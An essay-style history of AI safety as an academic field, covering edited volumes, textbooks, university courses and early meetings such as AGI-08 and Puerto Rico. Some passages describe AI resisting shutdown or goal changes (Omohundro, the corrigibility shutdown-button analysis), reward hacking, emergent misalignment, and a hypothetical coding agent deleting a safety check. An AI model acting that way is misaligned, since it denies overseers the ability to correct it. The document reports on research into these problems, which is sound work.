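Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited the second volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, which has a 2012 copyright date but came out in April 2013. The "singularity" in its title covers both Good's intelligence explosion and the idea that people could reach a similar level by enhancing their own minds or copying them into computers. The editors invited computer scientists, philosophers, economists and others to write peer-reviewed essays for or against these ideas, and asked them to state the claims in a form that evidence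 could disprove.

The contents page on the book's website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, shows how the editors arranged the debate. After an introduction come 19 essays in four parts:

- Part 1 has four essays on whether artificial superintelligence is coming.
- Part 2 has five on its dangers.
- Part 3 has four on enhanced or "posthuman" minds.
- Part 4 has six by sceptics.

Seventeen of the 19 essays have at least one signed reply printed directly after them, and there are 21 replies in all.

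In the first exchange, for example, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, defended three claims: human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, vastly superhuman AI would probably follow it, and the result could destroy everything people value unless someone controls the process. The economist Robin Hanson replied that these worries have little to do with AI as such. He argued that when change is faster, each generation differs more from its descendants, so conflict between generations would grow even if the descendants were human.

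In Part 4 the roles are reversed. Theodore Modis argued that the singularity cannot happen, and Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two of the idea's best-known advocates, replied. Yudkowsky replied to an essay predicting a slowdown.

The editors gave each critic a particular text to answer, so both sides discussed the same version of an argument. In a scattered literature, sceptics and proponents can write for years without doing so. The format also drew in established academics, such as the philosopher Colin Allen and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who might otherwise have ignored the debate. These replies are probably the volume's clearest contribution, since most of the essayists would have written something similar without it. But the essayists had no right of reply, so the debate stopped after one round. Five of the 21 replies came from people who also had essays in the book, so fewer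 outsiders took part than the number suggests.

The early comments on Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* were warm, but Springer chose which ones to print. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey was impressed that scepticism had a whole section "rather than just a token chapter". David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists, saw signs of a new field that might be called "Singularity Studies". The field grew, but under other names. Three years later, the editor of the next volume described "singularity" as a term that academics had largely discredited.

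### A citable outlet

The philosopher Vincent Müller edited *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which grew out of AGI-Impacts, a conference in Oxford in December 2012. Müller first published a selection of the conference papers as a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. According to Müller (2016), readers downloaded papers from the issue about 20,000 times in the first year, and three of the journal's five most downloaded papers came from it. This interest led the publisher to propose a book. Nine of the book's eleven main chapters come from the journal issue. Müller added one by Daniel Dewey, on preventing disaster if AI suddenly becomes superintelligent, and one by Mark Bishop, who saw no good reason to fear this.

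Researchers applying for jobs or grants need publications that a committee will recognise, and blog posts and institutes' technical reports seldom count. Müller gave his contributors such publications through a conference, followed by a journal and a book. One contributor, Steve Omohundro, argued that even a machine built to win at chess would have reasons to acquire resources by harmful means. Another, Roman Yampolskiy, examined how to stop a system from finding pointless ways to satisfy its own goals. Miles Brundage, a doctoral student who later led policy research at OpenAI, wrote on the limits of programming ethics into machines. In 2014, students interested in AI risk had few academic places to publish.

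But most of this benefit came from the journal issue. By the time the book appeared, the nine older papers were already citable and had averaged more than 2,000 downloads each. The book added two chapters and an updated editorial, and it put the collection in libraries.

The editorial has aged well. Müller saw a divide opening between people worried about existential risk and those worried about the ordinary ethics of AI, such as its military use. He thought both sides could be wrong and ought to talk to each other. He also doubted whether rigorous research was possible on something so little understood.

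### Scattered texts in one place

Yampolskiy himself edited the fourth volume, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018). It reprints 11 texts from 2000 to 2017 under the heading "Concerns of Luminaries", followed by 17 new chapters under "Responses of Scholars". The reprints are in chronological order, starting with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a magazine article by the computer scientist Bill Joy that called for abandoning some dangerous technologies. They also include Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", Nate Soares on how a machine might learn human values, and an experimental paper by Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, which found that very slightly altered images could still fool an image classifier after being printed and photographed.

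A newcomer could use the book to follow a subject across two decades. Joy's article is followed by Kurzweil's reply that defensive technology will develop alongside the dangers, and in a new chapter Mark Walker argues that weapons reliably arrive before the defences against them. Two new chapters continue the subject of Soares's chapter, proposing a way to measure how far a person's preferences are from ethical principles and discussing whose values should count when a machine serves many people. The paper by Kurakin and his co-authors is followed by a survey of the kind of attack it describes.

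But readers have to find most of these connections themselves. Yampolskiy did not pair the new chapters with the old ones as Eden and colleagues had paired essays and critics, and the publisher advertised that readers could take the chapters in any order. A reviewer in *International Affairs* thought the chapters were well integrated and a must-read for several audiences. But Pavuna (2019), reviewing *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* for a Croatian journal of international studies, thought the new chapters were unconnected, and the contents page supports this view. Pavuna also pointed out that Phil Torres's proposal to let a friendly superintelligence watch over humanity contradicts most of the rest of the book.

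Reviewers also disagreed about the intended reader. Pavuna believed the book's main aim was to bring the subject to the wider public, while another reviewer, J. Beidler, thought it best suited to specialists. Both judgements are understandable, since the book includes a magazine polemic, a mathematician's account of psychological trauma and a chapter on securing robot software.

Unlike the early AI papers in *Computers and Thought*, most of the papers Yampolskiy reprinted could be found with a web search when his book appeared. His selection still saved time for readers who did not know what to search for.

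### Two claims to be first

Müller called *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) "the first edited volume on the risks of AI", and the publisher's description made much the same claim. This is true only if it means the first volume entirely about those risks. Part 2 of *Singularity Hypotheses*, published three years earlier, contained five essays on the dangers of superintelligence, though the rest of that book covered other topics. By the time of the 2020 paperback, the description of Müller's volume had changed to "one of the first books".

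The publisher also described Yampolskiy's 2018 volume as the first of its kind to concentrate on the technical side from a computer scientist's point of view, and said competing books were philosophical and aimed at general readers. This is unfair to Müller's volume, which had the same publisher. It contained technical proposals for keeping an AI's goals stable, and Yampolskiy had written one of its more technical chapters. The 2018 book also has plenty of philosophy. It was arguably the first to combine long-term AI safety with computer security, which the earlier volumes barely covered.

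### Volumes since 2023

Two recent collections continue the line that began in 2008. SJ Beard, Martin Rees, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas edited *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), an introduction to the study of existential risk. AI again has a chapter alongside chapters on other dangers, this time a history of AI existential safety by Burden and colleagues. Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) collects research texts to accompany the introduction. Both books are free to read online.

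The larger handbooks cover governance and law rather than technical alignment research, which changes too quickly for a handbook to stay current. Oxford University Press published *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in print in 2024, edited by Justin Bullock and six others, and Cambridge University Press published Nathalie Smuha's handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI in 2025. If Webster is right that publishers seldom commission handbooks for emerging fields, these two suggest that publishers now see AI governance as established.

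### Delay, price and quality

The complaints Webster collected about edited volumes apply to some of these four more than others. Delay is the easiest to check. Yudkowsky's chapter took 22 months to be published. Muehlhauser, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, linked to a preprint by the end of March 2012, a year before the book came out. The papers from Müller's conference took about three years to appear as a book. Earlier versions were available in all three cases, so the delay mattered more to contributors who needed the finished publication than to readers who wanted the ideas.

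*Global Catastrophic Risks* cost £25 in hardback, a moderate price for an academic book of more than 550 pages. Müller's 292-page volume cost £82, and the paperback four years later was still $54.95. Few students would pay that for papers mostly available elsewhere, and experiments in other sciences suggest that researchers use books more when they are cheaper. The newer open-access volumes are free to read.

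Even friendly reviewers found the quality uneven. Baum noticed missing references in several chapters of the 2008 book and thought some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others. In *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, Häggström (2018) predicted that Yampolskiy's book would quickly become essential reading, but said its quality varied. He had written one of the chapters and advised readers to discount his praise accordingly. Pavuna thought a few chapters came close to science fiction, but called the book a good start.

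The criticism that these books had little peer review is mostly wrong for the earlier ones. Eden and colleagues had their essays reviewed, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft was under review when they posted it. *Nature* described the contents of *Global Catastrophic Risks* as peer-reviewed, and most of Müller's chapters had already been published in a journal. The criticism applies more to the 2018 volume. Review of its reprinted pieces had ranged from magazine editing to scientific peer review. The publisher advertised the standing of the new chapters' contributors but did not advertise a review process.

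### Would journals have taken the work?

Defenders of these books can reply that few journals would publish such research in the early years, and the record partly supports them. Before 2008, Yudkowsky's main technical writings were reports from his own institute. Bostrom had published on superintelligence in journals, but minor ones. Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small meeting of enthusiasts.

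The reply is weaker from about 2010, because philosophy journals, at least, were publishing work on the subject before two of the four volumes appeared. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published David Chalmers's long philosophical analysis of the singularity in 2010 and then a debate about it. *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's paper on the motives of superintelligent machines in 2012 and later a review of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Nazaretyan, 2014). Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published a paper on safety engineering for advanced AI in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2013.

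Sympathetic editors account for some of this. Müller edited both the special issue of *Minds and Machines* that contained Bostrom's paper and the issue of another journal that became his own edited book. Authors who did not know an editor like him may have found it harder to publish. The record shows that publication was possible, but it omits rejected papers, so it is unclear how often authors failed.

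*How we define AI safety tools*, from ETO, a group that tracks research trends, notes that the field still has no authoritative journal. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are now setting up a peer-reviewed journal for alignment, according to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*. *An alignment journal features and policies* argues that the journal is needed because workshops filter poorly for quality and give authors no formal publication, while online forums review only the most popular work in depth. Much the same case was made earlier for edited volumes.

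### Influence compared with *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems*

Two useful comparisons from the same decade are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a single-author book, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a free preprint by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The preprint describes five problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately: avoiding side effects, preventing systems from gaming their rewards, supervising them when human feedback is scarce, letting them explore safely, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

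Citation counts are a poor way to compare these works with the edited volumes. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, gathered Google Scholar counts for research on the safety of very advanced AI, including book chapters. They warn that a count at best measures how much people discuss a work. The top of their ranking depends heavily on where they draw the field's boundary, because papers that also interest people working on topics such as self-driving cars have a much larger audience. They aimed for near-complete coverage only from 2016 onwards, which leaves out the first two volumes and *Superintelligence*.

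Reprints add another difficulty. Machine-learning researchers often cite the paper by Kurakin and his co-authors, but for reasons unconnected with Yampolskiy's book. Häggström based part of a 2016 book on papers by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, two years before Yampolskiy reprinted them. Yampolskiy chose these texts because they were influential, so counting their citations as evidence of his volume's influence would introduce selection bias.

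Reference lists offer a small but more direct test. Burden and colleagues' history of AI existential safety has 82 notes. They cite *Superintelligence*, and nine link to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but none cites a chapter from the four volumes. The notes cite the 2008 conference paper for Omohundro's "drives", not the reprint. They cite *Creating Friendly AI* for Yudkowsky's ideas, although he had asked people to stop linking to it.

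The same notes also show the test's weakness. They never cite *Concrete Problems*, but Burden and colleagues describe three sets of safety tests for AI systems that all cover problems on that paper's list, such as side effects and safe exploration. The list had become so familiar that they could use its categories without mentioning where they came from. A chapter in an edited volume could also have influenced work that doesn't cite it, but none of the four volumes left a list of problems that researchers so clearly adopted. *Global Catastrophic Risks* helped put AI on a list of dangers, which is useful to funders but doesn't give engineers specific problems to work on.

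Even the effect of *Superintelligence* is uncertain. Burden and colleagues say only that its publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding. Deep learning had taken off just two years before the book came out, and the book might have had far fewer readers without that progress.

Some chapters were useful for a time. Müller and Bostrom's survey of when AI experts expected human-level machines, which appeared in another collection that Müller edited, on the philosophy of AI in general, became a standard reference for forecasts. People cited it because it contained numbers they could not easily get elsewhere. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was the introduction given to newcomers for several years. In 2013 he recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as a compact overview for readers waiting for Bostrom's book, which came out in 2014 and took over that role.

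## Textbooks and courses in AI safety

Because a textbook has one author or a small team, it can use terms consistently, and later chapters can build on earlier ones. Few chapters in Yampolskiy's 2018 volume relied on one another. A textbook can also include exercises, since its author knows what readers have already learned. Choosing its topics amounts to deciding what the field covers. Students will tend to see a topic with its own chapter as a central problem, and may never hear of one the author left out.

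Exercises are hard to write for much of AI safety because a teacher has to be able to check the answers. Nobody could yet write an answer key for whether a very capable AI system would hide its goals, for example. Exercises on the mathematical parts are easier to write. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) contains lecture notes, coding problems and exercises with solutions from a month-long, full-time alignment course for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

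### From a few pages to whole books

AI safety appeared in a general textbook long before it had a textbook of its own. The first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) raised the question of what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. The third edition (2009) listed the end of the human race among the possible risks and referred readers to Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so at least one chapter from the edited volumes reached a wide student audience.

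The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020) changed a basic assumption of the book. Earlier editions assumed that designers give a machine a fixed objective. The fourth allows for a machine that is unsure what people want, and explains why it may have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing 10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the owner knows which is true and can switch the machine off, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, because the owner would stop a harmful plan and the result would be 0 instead of −10.

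According to the book's website, more than 1,500 schools have adopted it. It therefore reaches students who never chose to study safety, but only a small part of this very long book covers the subject, and lecturers can skip that part.

Anyone who wanted to learn more had to rely on papers and forum posts. In 2021 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compiled AGI Safety Fundamentals, a week-by-week reading list for small discussion groups. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The training organisation BlueDot Impact later ran the programme as AI Safety Fundamentals. Local groups could easily copy the format. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week version with weekly meetings and no work between them. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows a newer BlueDot curriculum on five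 Monday evenings in November and December 2026, with places for 10 to 12 people.

One of the two dedicated textbooks grew out of such a list. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught a seminar at two of France's elite *écoles normales supérieures* (ENS). *AI Safety Textbook*, an early proposal to turn the seminar into a book, was posted on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects. It describes the seminar's syllabus as loosely inspired by AI Safety Fundamentals. In another Manifund proposal, the team complained that courses relied on a patchwork of links that varied in depth and style. The resulting book, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), is available free online from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA).

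The other is Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Hendrycks posted the 603-page text in November 2024 for readers with no background in AI or philosophy. It is modular, so they can choose their chapters. The book is free online, and is also available in print and as an audiobook.

### Two maps of the field

The two books overlap less than their titles suggest.

| Subject | Hendrycks | Grey and colleagues |
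|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | Chapter 1: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Chapter 2: misuse, misalignment, systemic risks |
| How AI works and where it is heading | Chapter 2 | Chapter 1 |
| Survey of possible remedies | No chapter | Chapter 3 |
| Testing what systems can do and tend to do | Part of a section in chapter 3 | Chapter 5 |
| Specifying the right goal | Part of a section in chapter 3 | Chapter 6 |
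| Systems that learn the wrong goal | Part of a section in chapter 3 | Chapter 7 |
| Supervising systems more able than people | No section | Chapter 8 |
| Understanding a system's inner workings | Part of a section in chapter 3 | Chapter 9 |
| Safety engineering | Chapter 4 | No chapter |
| Complex systems | Chapter 5 | No chapter |
| Ethics, law and wellbeing | Chapter 6 | No chapter |
| Competition and cooperation | Chapter 7 | Part of chapter 2 |
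| Governance | Chapter 8 | Chapter 4 |

Hendrycks puts most of the technical work on individual AI systems into one chapter of eight, while Grey and colleagues give it five of nine. Hendrycks fills the space this frees with ideas from older disciplines. The safety engineering chapter, for example, covers "nines of reliability". A system that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three nines, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. A system that acts 10,000 times a day fails about ten times a day with three nines and about once with four.

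Grey and colleagues instead spend a whole chapter on how a system can keep its abilities in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an AI player on a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player often ran skilfully past it to the right.

If a company's coding agent deleted a safety check for slowing it down, and customers lost their data, a newcomer trained on Hendrycks would probably ask why one deleted check was enough to cause an accident, and whether competition had rushed the release. A newcomer trained on the *Atlas* would be more likely to ask whether the training had rewarded speed too heavily or taught the agent a goal that nobody intended. The first would see the main problem as managing a dangerous technology in a competitive society, and the second as controlling a trained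 system's goals.

Grey and colleagues make a similar comparison in *AI Safety Atlas*, a 2025 Manifund funding request, and call the books complementary. They slightly exaggerate how much Hendrycks condenses, saying that his book covers alignment and robustness in a single subsection when each has its own section. They may also add chapters on cybersecurity, systems theory and research on many interacting AI systems, which would bring their coverage closer to Hendrycks's.

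University courses lay out the field in other ways. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2026, begins by treating human feedback as a voting problem. Suppose three people compare answers A, B and C from a chatbot. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Developers often train a model by giving each answer a single score, but no set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Roth's students read Arrow's impossibility theorem, a classic result on the limits of voting rules. Of the two textbooks, only Hendrycks's has a section on combining people's interests, and it is in the ethics chapter.

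UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026), also called "AI Alignment", focuses on how machines learn from human demonstrations, preferences and feedback. Two alignment courses taught in the same term could therefore have almost no readings in common.

### Who uses the textbooks

In their 2025 proposal, Grey and colleagues counted more than 400 students on courses that used the *Atlas*:

- ML4Good, a series of short training camps, had 250 a year.
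- University courses at ENS Ulm and Saclay had about 100 a year.
- AI Safety Collab, an introductory programme, had about 80.
- A group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver had 30 to 50.

Grey and colleagues describe this adoption as largely organic because they spent nothing on marketing. But CeSIA created ML4Good and offers the ENS course, so about three-quarters of these students were on programmes closely tied to the book's publisher. The Vancouver group is better evidence of organic adoption. Its organiser called the *Atlas* the best and most up-to-date introduction available, and the group decided to use it again.

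Hendrycks's figures have the same weakness. Smith (2025) reports in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that the Center for AI Safety had taught over 500 students with the book by June 2025, but it did so through its own online course. Others use the book too. For example, a 2026–27 graduate course on mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Academy in Toronto suggests it as reading, alongside the Iliad materials and lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. In October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced in *AISN #83* that the centre had also started a free introductory course on the teaching platform Coursera.

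Grey and colleagues made Mandarin their first priority for translation, but budgeted for help with a Chinese translation only if they raised €134,000 for the year. If they raised €183,000, they promised five professional translations.

Enrolments, translations and downloads measure reach, but not whether anyone understood the material or, in the case of downloads, even opened the file. Grey and colleagues also ask readers to rate each chapter, and have reported averages of 4.2 out of 5 for newer chapters and 3.7 for older ones. These ratings help in deciding what to rewrite, but readers can find a chapter clear and still be unable to apply it. Measuring learning would require testing readers before and after they study the material, preferably with a comparison group that spent the same number of hours on a reading list.

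### Harvard's course in 2025 and 2026

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, first taught the graduate course CS 2881R in autumn 2025. While planning it, he asked for ideas in *Call for suggestions*. He wanted to cover many ways AI could go wrong, from malfunction to loss of control, and to borrow lessons from software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. Of these fields, only software security had a clear place in the published schedule. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) lists 13 lectures, which start with an introduction, then cover how companies train language models, and end with possible futures for AI. The readings were mainly papers, reports and blog posts. Barak had endorsed Hendrycks's textbook but didn't build the course around it.

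Applicants to Harvard's AI safety course had to complete a "homework zero", which Barak set in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). The task was to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. The head teaching assistant reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. About 65 took the course.

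Those students then reproduced one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. For the final project they wrote a five-to-ten-page paper and presented a poster. One group, in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits, such as a liking for owls, from lists of numbers the other model generated. The assistant thinks this kind of work suits universities, because many safety papers report little more than that a method worked, and somebody should find out when it stops working. Reproducing a paper's main figure also solves part of the exercise problem, since a teacher can check the result fairly easily.

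In an end-of-term survey (Harvard, 2025), the 35 students who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. They rated the feedback on their work lower, at 3.59. These scores measure satisfaction, and the projects are better evidence of learning. But every admitted student had already shown in homework zero that they could reproduce a research result, so a good final paper may reflect selection more than teaching. Harvard could compare each student's entry homework with their later work, though most students did the later work in groups.

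One student complained that the course took current industry research "as gospel" and that publishing the lectures on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Eight of the ten guest lecturers named on the 2025 schedule worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barak explained in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that his OpenAI colleagues accepted invitations more often and that he knew better which of them would suit the course. He had disclosed his OpenAI job as a possible conflict of interest and told students they could raise concerns with the university.

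The course returned in autumn 2026. Windows on Theory (2026), Barak's blog, carries students' notes on the first six lectures. Each has a fairly close counterpart in 2025:

| 2026 lecture | Speaker in 2026 | Closest lecture in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | | 1. Introduction |
| 2. Cyber capabilities | Nicholas Carlini | 3. Jailbreaks, prompt injection and security |
| 3. Modern training and inference | Boaz Barak | 2. Modern training |
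| 4. Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories | Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo | 6. Recursive self-improvement |
| 5. Economics of AI | Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones | 9. Economic impacts |
| 6. Grading, reward hacking and alignment | John Schulman | 8. Scheming, reward hacking and deception |

In 2026, Barak moved economics and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) much closer to the start of the course. Carlini, a security researcher, lectured in both years. Judging by the titles, he moved from attacks on AI systems to attacks that AI systems can carry out. Two academic economists replaced OpenAI's chief economist as speakers. The first half of the 2025 course had two lectures on the rules that companies write for their models' behaviour, but none of the first six lectures in 2026 was on this topic.

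### Whether a textbook can come too early

Supporters of an early textbook argue mainly that it would save readers time. Grey and colleagues borrow the idea of "interpretive labor", the effort a reader spends on understanding an explanation. Writing a clear explanation takes the same number of hours however many people read it, but every reader of a poor one has to spend extra time on it.

They estimate that upgrading one section would take at least 20 hours. Each of the nine chapters has three to five sections, so revising the whole book would take at least 540 to 900 hours. With 400 readers, the time saved would match the time spent if each reader saved between 1.35 and 2.25 hours compared with what they would otherwise have read. That seems easily achievable. But the saving promised in the proposal is much larger, at hundreds of collective hours for every hour of work. Even at 200 hours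 saved per hour worked, a 540-hour revision would have to save each of the 400 readers 270 hours. Harvard's students spent only about 110 hours on the whole of CS 2881R, including lectures, so a saving on the promised scale would require many times more readers.

A textbook may help teachers more than students. At Harvard, Barak could call on well-known researchers, and the head teaching assistant spent a lot of time on the assignments. A lecturer without such help could start from a textbook.

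One objection is that a textbook fixes assumptions before the field has justified them. Kuhn expected textbooks to follow agreement, and Mead and Conway could write theirs early only because students' chips soon showed whether the method worked. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a draft of the *Atlas*'s third chapter, gives an example. Alex Turner was the lead author of a mathematical result often cited to support the idea that very different goals would lead AI systems to seek power. Turner now considers the theorem a poor way to think about the problem, but a textbook that had presented it as a foundation would still be teaching it. The draft also warns that many of the field's essential terms are hard to define.

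So far there is little sign that the two textbooks have settled the field's assumptions. They differ on the main problems, and the courses at Harvard, Pennsylvania and Amherst each divide the subject differently. This could change if most teachers came to depend on one book, as happened in bioethics.

Reading lists can also entrench assumptions, because organisers often keep a list's categories for years even though the list is easy to change. The MIT group still has one unit on "outer alignment", giving a system the right objective, and another on "inner alignment", making sure that the trained system pursues it. Both terms date from 2019. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) shows that the group renamed a different unit from "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" to "Trends & Timelines" between the spring and summer of 2026, but kept that unit's description and left the two alignment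 units in place. The *Atlas* splits the problem in much the same way, under the names "specification" and "generalization".

The other objection, that a textbook goes out of date within months, has better support. Both versions of Hendrycks's preprint are from November 2024, and the print book is a first edition dated 2025. Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. By that summer, applicants to a Harvard course had to reproduce it as an entry test, but the newest dedicated textbook in print did not cover it. One of Barak's students noted that Barak sometimes assigned papers published the same week.

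Grey and colleagues can revise online, but they have also struggled to keep up with new research. They wrote in 2025 that they couldn't do it without help from AI tools, and they wanted to upgrade all nine chapters, the oldest of which were little more than a year old. The chapter on generalization relied mainly on a few papers from DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

But some subjects date faster than others. Hendrycks's chapters on safety engineering, ethics and game theory draw on decades of earlier work and will probably stay current much longer than the sections on monitoring or the speed of AI development. The Harvard course similarly kept much the same subjects in its second year but changed their order and the speakers. A printed book could therefore teach the older material, while teachers add recent papers on the rest. The book would still have to present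 contested arguments as contested.

### How newcomers find their way

Newcomers to AI safety often get guidance from other people. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (2026) presents advice that Madeleine L collected mainly in one-to-one conversations at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference, in September 2026. She "became a believer" in such conversations because she learned something or changed her mind at least slightly in every one. Even when she had already thought of something herself, hearing it from someone else made her reconsider her plans. The advice she put first was to do things, ideally with other people, because they help a beginner correct mistaken views quickly.

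She went to an event designed around one-to-one meetings, and people who dislike such meetings are less likely to attend or write about it afterwards. Her questions were also mostly about how to enter the field. Students can learn about reward hacking from a textbook, but not whether they themselves should apply for a doctorate.

More experienced people have noticed how often these conversations repeat. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a 2024 post, answers questions its author kept hearing from junior people at three conferences, in the belief that a written answer would reach more of them. Text can probably replace that part of the conversation, but *How to be an AI safety research engineer* still recommends emailing researchers about their papers and going to conferences and shared offices.

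Newcomers have to know which written guides are still good. When an undergraduate asked for directions in *Asking for AI Safety Career Advice*, someone replied with the usual list of guides and courses. They named AI Safety Fundamentals as the main introduction people recommend, but added that it might have "lost its way a bit".

Even the Harvard course attracted students who were already involved in the field. Jay Chooi, who introduced himself in the first student blog post of 2025 (Chooi, Siwek and Wang), helped run Harvard's AI safety student group and chose the class partly because he liked Barak's views. According to the 2026 notes on Windows on Theory, Idil Ada, a second-year undergraduate, was already researching how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get them to break their rules. A course may still give such students deeper knowledge and research practice.

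## Workshops, conferences and special interest groups in AI safety

Most of what happens at any meeting goes unrecorded. The conversations that helped Madeleine L at EAGxOxford, for example, left no public record apart from her own notes. Papers, open letters, grants and new organisations are easier to trace. For several AI safety meetings since 2008, documents show who attended and what came afterwards. They also show that people had often begun, or even finished, the work before the meeting.

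### Two papers that came before their meetings

"The Basic AI Drives" argues that almost any capable AI would resist being switched off or having its goals changed. Researchers usually cite it as a paper from the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08), held in Memphis in March 2008, but Omohundro (2007) had posted it on his own website the previous November and revised it in January.

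AGI-08's *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence* (2008) took place after the main conference. Its organisers wrote that participants at earlier conferences had discussed the social effects of artificial general intelligence without always knowing the technical details. They wanted a discussion that drew on the research just presented. The ten talks ranged from open-source AI to consciousness.

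In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) credits people in the room, particularly the researcher Carl Shulman, with comments that led to additions to the paper. One of Shulman's points was an exception to the argument that an AI will normally keep its goals, because a version of itself with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. The AI might gain by making itself value revenge and letting rivals see this, so that they would be afraid to attack. The additions were already online when Omohundro spoke, so the comments had probably reached him before the workshop, which gave the paper an audience and a place in a published volume.

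Seven years later, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied how to build an AI without one of these drives. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. A shutdown button shows why this is difficult. Suppose an AI scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down. It will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 12, it will try to get the button pressed. If they set both scores at 10, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to keep the button working or to make sure that any systems it builds will obey the button. None of the proposals examined in the paper met all its conditions.

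The paper appeared in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, attached to the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four authors worked, had already released it. MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 in *New paper* (2014) and said the workshop had accepted it. The workshop gave the authors a citation outside MIRI and an audience that might never have visited MIRI's website.

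The term "corrigibility" is still in use. AAAI (2025) listed it as a keyword in the call for alignment papers for its 2026 conference, and researchers at an AAAI workshop in 2026 were still working from the 2015 paper's conditions. The Austin workshop probably contributed little to this, since the paper was free online from the start.

### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The best-documented case of an AI safety meeting leading to research funding began in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, brought together about 80 AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Frickel and Gross would expect support from people of this standing to help a new movement.

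The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a programme of three-hour sessions of short talks and panels, on subjects from jobs to the intelligence explosion. Both full days also had more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could share another person's statements without permission.

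The meeting's main products were an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and a longer document on research priorities. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which helped to support the conference, reported over 70 signatories on 11 January in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number eventually passed 8,000, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) maintains that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, but that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. However, many of those present, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell, needed no persuading, and signing a letter takes much less commitment than changing one's research.

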